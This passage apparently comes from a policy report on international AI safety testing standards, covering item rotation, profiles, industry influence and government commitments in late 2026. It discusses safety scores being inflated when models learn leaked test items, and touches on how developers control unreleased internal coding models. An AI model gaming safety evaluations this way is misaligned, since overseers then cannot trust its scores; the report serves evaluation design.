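A short companion document, or profile, could supply the figures that part 8 leaves out. For example, the Network could publish a profile that requires 300 items, five attempts and a named grader, and expires after a year. Two laboratories that followed part 8 and the same profile would have comparable results, and a mistake in the profile would do only limited damage.

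#### Developers train for the test

Once a score affects sales or market access, developers have a strong reason to improve it. That is good if a model becomes better at refusing harmful requests in general, but not if it has only learned the test items.

The standard should keep the procedure stable and make the test items replaceable. An institute could write 300 items and replace 100 of them each year, including any that have become public. But the new items may be easier or harder than the old ones, which would change a model's score even if the model had not changed.

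Older models can help separate the two causes. Suppose a new model passes 90% of the old items and 75% of the replacements. The institute also runs five older models, all released before anyone wrote either set, on both sets. If those models do equally well on both, the new model has probably trained on the old items. If they also score about 15 points lower on the replacements, the replacements are probably harder. This is another reason for laboratories to keep exact copies of models with downloadable weights.

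#### Everyone agrees on the weakest version

Delegates who can't agree on a requirement can usually agree on a vaguer one, such as "appropriate" testing. The temptation to settle for vague wording is greater when a standard has legal effect. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) notes that following a standard is usually optional, while complying with the EU AI Act is mandatory. A company that would ignore a strict voluntary standard therefore has a good reason to fight a strict standard that supports a law.

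One answer is to offer more than one level. At the basic level, a laboratory could check its machine grader on a sample of English responses. At a higher level, native speakers would check it in every language the product supports. Countries that oppose the higher level could vote for the document without having to require it at home. Many companies would then choose the basic level, so governments that want more would have to require it in their contracts or laws.

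The committee can also leave pass marks out, since countries can share a test and still set their own.

#### Large companies dominate

A large developer can pay several experts to attend meetings for years, and its subsidiaries may be able to join several national bodies. Companies can also try to shape the debate outside the committees. OpenAI released its own proposals for international AI safety standards in September 2026, ahead of Sam Altman's address to the United Nations, according to *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (Curi, 2026).

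Companies know more about their models than anyone else, so excluding them would be a mistake. Publishing the employer of everyone who works on a draft would be more useful, as would paying for the time and travel of experts from universities, consumer groups and poorer countries. A laboratory with no financial tie to the method's authors should also repeat the test before the vote.

Companies don't always push for weaker rules. A dominant developer might prefer a test that smaller rivals can't afford. The trials by outsiders should therefore include a small laboratory that reports how much the test cost to run.

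#### The standard is obsolete when it comes out

If ISO and IEC publish part 8 in mid-2028, more than three and a half years will have passed since the first joint test it cites. Keeping part of the text fixed and updating the rest more often would help. ISO 4217, the standard for currency codes, already works this way. It sets out the system of three-letter codes, such as EUR, and a maintenance agency updates the list without waiting for a new edition.

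The Network could do the same job for AI tests by maintaining the approved item sets, graders and profiles. It would need clear rules about who can add or remove them, because a test that changes every few months would be hard to write into law. It might also need to involve countries outside the Network, such as China, for them to trust the updates.

Companies' safety frameworks could also supply some of the fast-changing content. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining these frameworks with the structure of international standards, which call for organisations to justify their criteria. A developer could then change its threshold for cyber risk within weeks but would have to explain the change in a fixed format.

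### What governments promised in late 2026

#### The Call for Control and the Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration cites the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models as earlier work. The Call is probably the 22-country call that Australia joined in September 2026, which Darth Sahara (2026) reported for the Russian technology site iXBT in *Австралия присоединилась к призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ*. According to that report, the countries wanted mandatory checks before release, independent evaluation and the sharing of data on serious incidents, but hadn't agreed on common rules or penalties.

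The Paris Declaration, the result of a meeting that President Macron hosted on 9 November, is more specific about testing. In the full text, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories make three commitments that matter for a standard:

- They will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. They recognise that the Network can help to make results comparable.
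- They will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format.
- They will create a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results.

The declaration sets no deadline or budget and names no one to run the repository. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could arguably keep this promise without changing anything. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

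It is also slightly unclear who signed. The Dutch ministry lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc lists six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The ministry names nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and Stanciuc adds a tenth, Sakana AI. The declaration's name also differs between documents. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).

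Who didn't sign matters more than these differences. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. Even the longer list includes only four of the Network's ten members, and Singapore isn't one of them. A framework written by the signatories alone would leave out Singapore, the country behind part 8, as well as the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries.

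A public repository would suit protocols and software better than test items. The signatories could build the standardised format on the reports AI companies already submit under the OECD's Hiroshima framework. *Inside AI risk management* begins an analysis of submissions under the framework's second version. The reports cover how companies manage risk, so a format for test results would need extra fields, such as the number of attempts and the margin of error.

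#### The UK institute's October paper

On 12 October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices the institute considers most urgent. The paper followed a United Nations speech in which the prime minister committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The institute wants to work with companies and others to develop best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". It says it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers.

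The paper argues that some risks now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model. Covering those risks would be new for standards. Part 8 is about systems such as chatbots, and a laboratory could follow it fully without learning how a developer controls an unreleased model that writes code inside the company. The institute is still at the beginning of the nine steps, because it has chosen problems to work on but many of the methods need further development.

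#### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. It wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

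The third guardrail depends most directly on testing standards. Burnham promised that the UK institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026, and offered its expertise to other countries. The government's Budget also allocated £500 million to a package that includes testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement doesn't give the share for testing.

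The following table separates what these commitments still have to deliver from the work that had started by early December 2026:

| Commitment | Still a promise | Work already begun |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Common rules and penalties | None documented beyond the call itself |
| UK institute's October paper | Best practice agreed with developers | The institute published its priorities |
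| Paris Declaration | Common framework, standardised findings and public repository | The Network's guidance and the OECD's reporting framework, both of which predate the declaration |
| Manchester Compact | An agreement among G20 members in 2027 | The government announced funding |

Until its law changes, Britain will also be asking other countries to support independent checks that it can't require from developers itself. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed among the gaps in British rules the lack of legal powers to access models and the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law.

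The larger obstacle is winning support abroad. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the British plan needs the backing of the United States and China. But Stan (2026) reports in *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that a White House official said in September that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. A common format for recording and reporting tests wouldn't need a new body, so Britain could pursue it through ISO and the Network, where American experts already take part, even without a G20 agreement.
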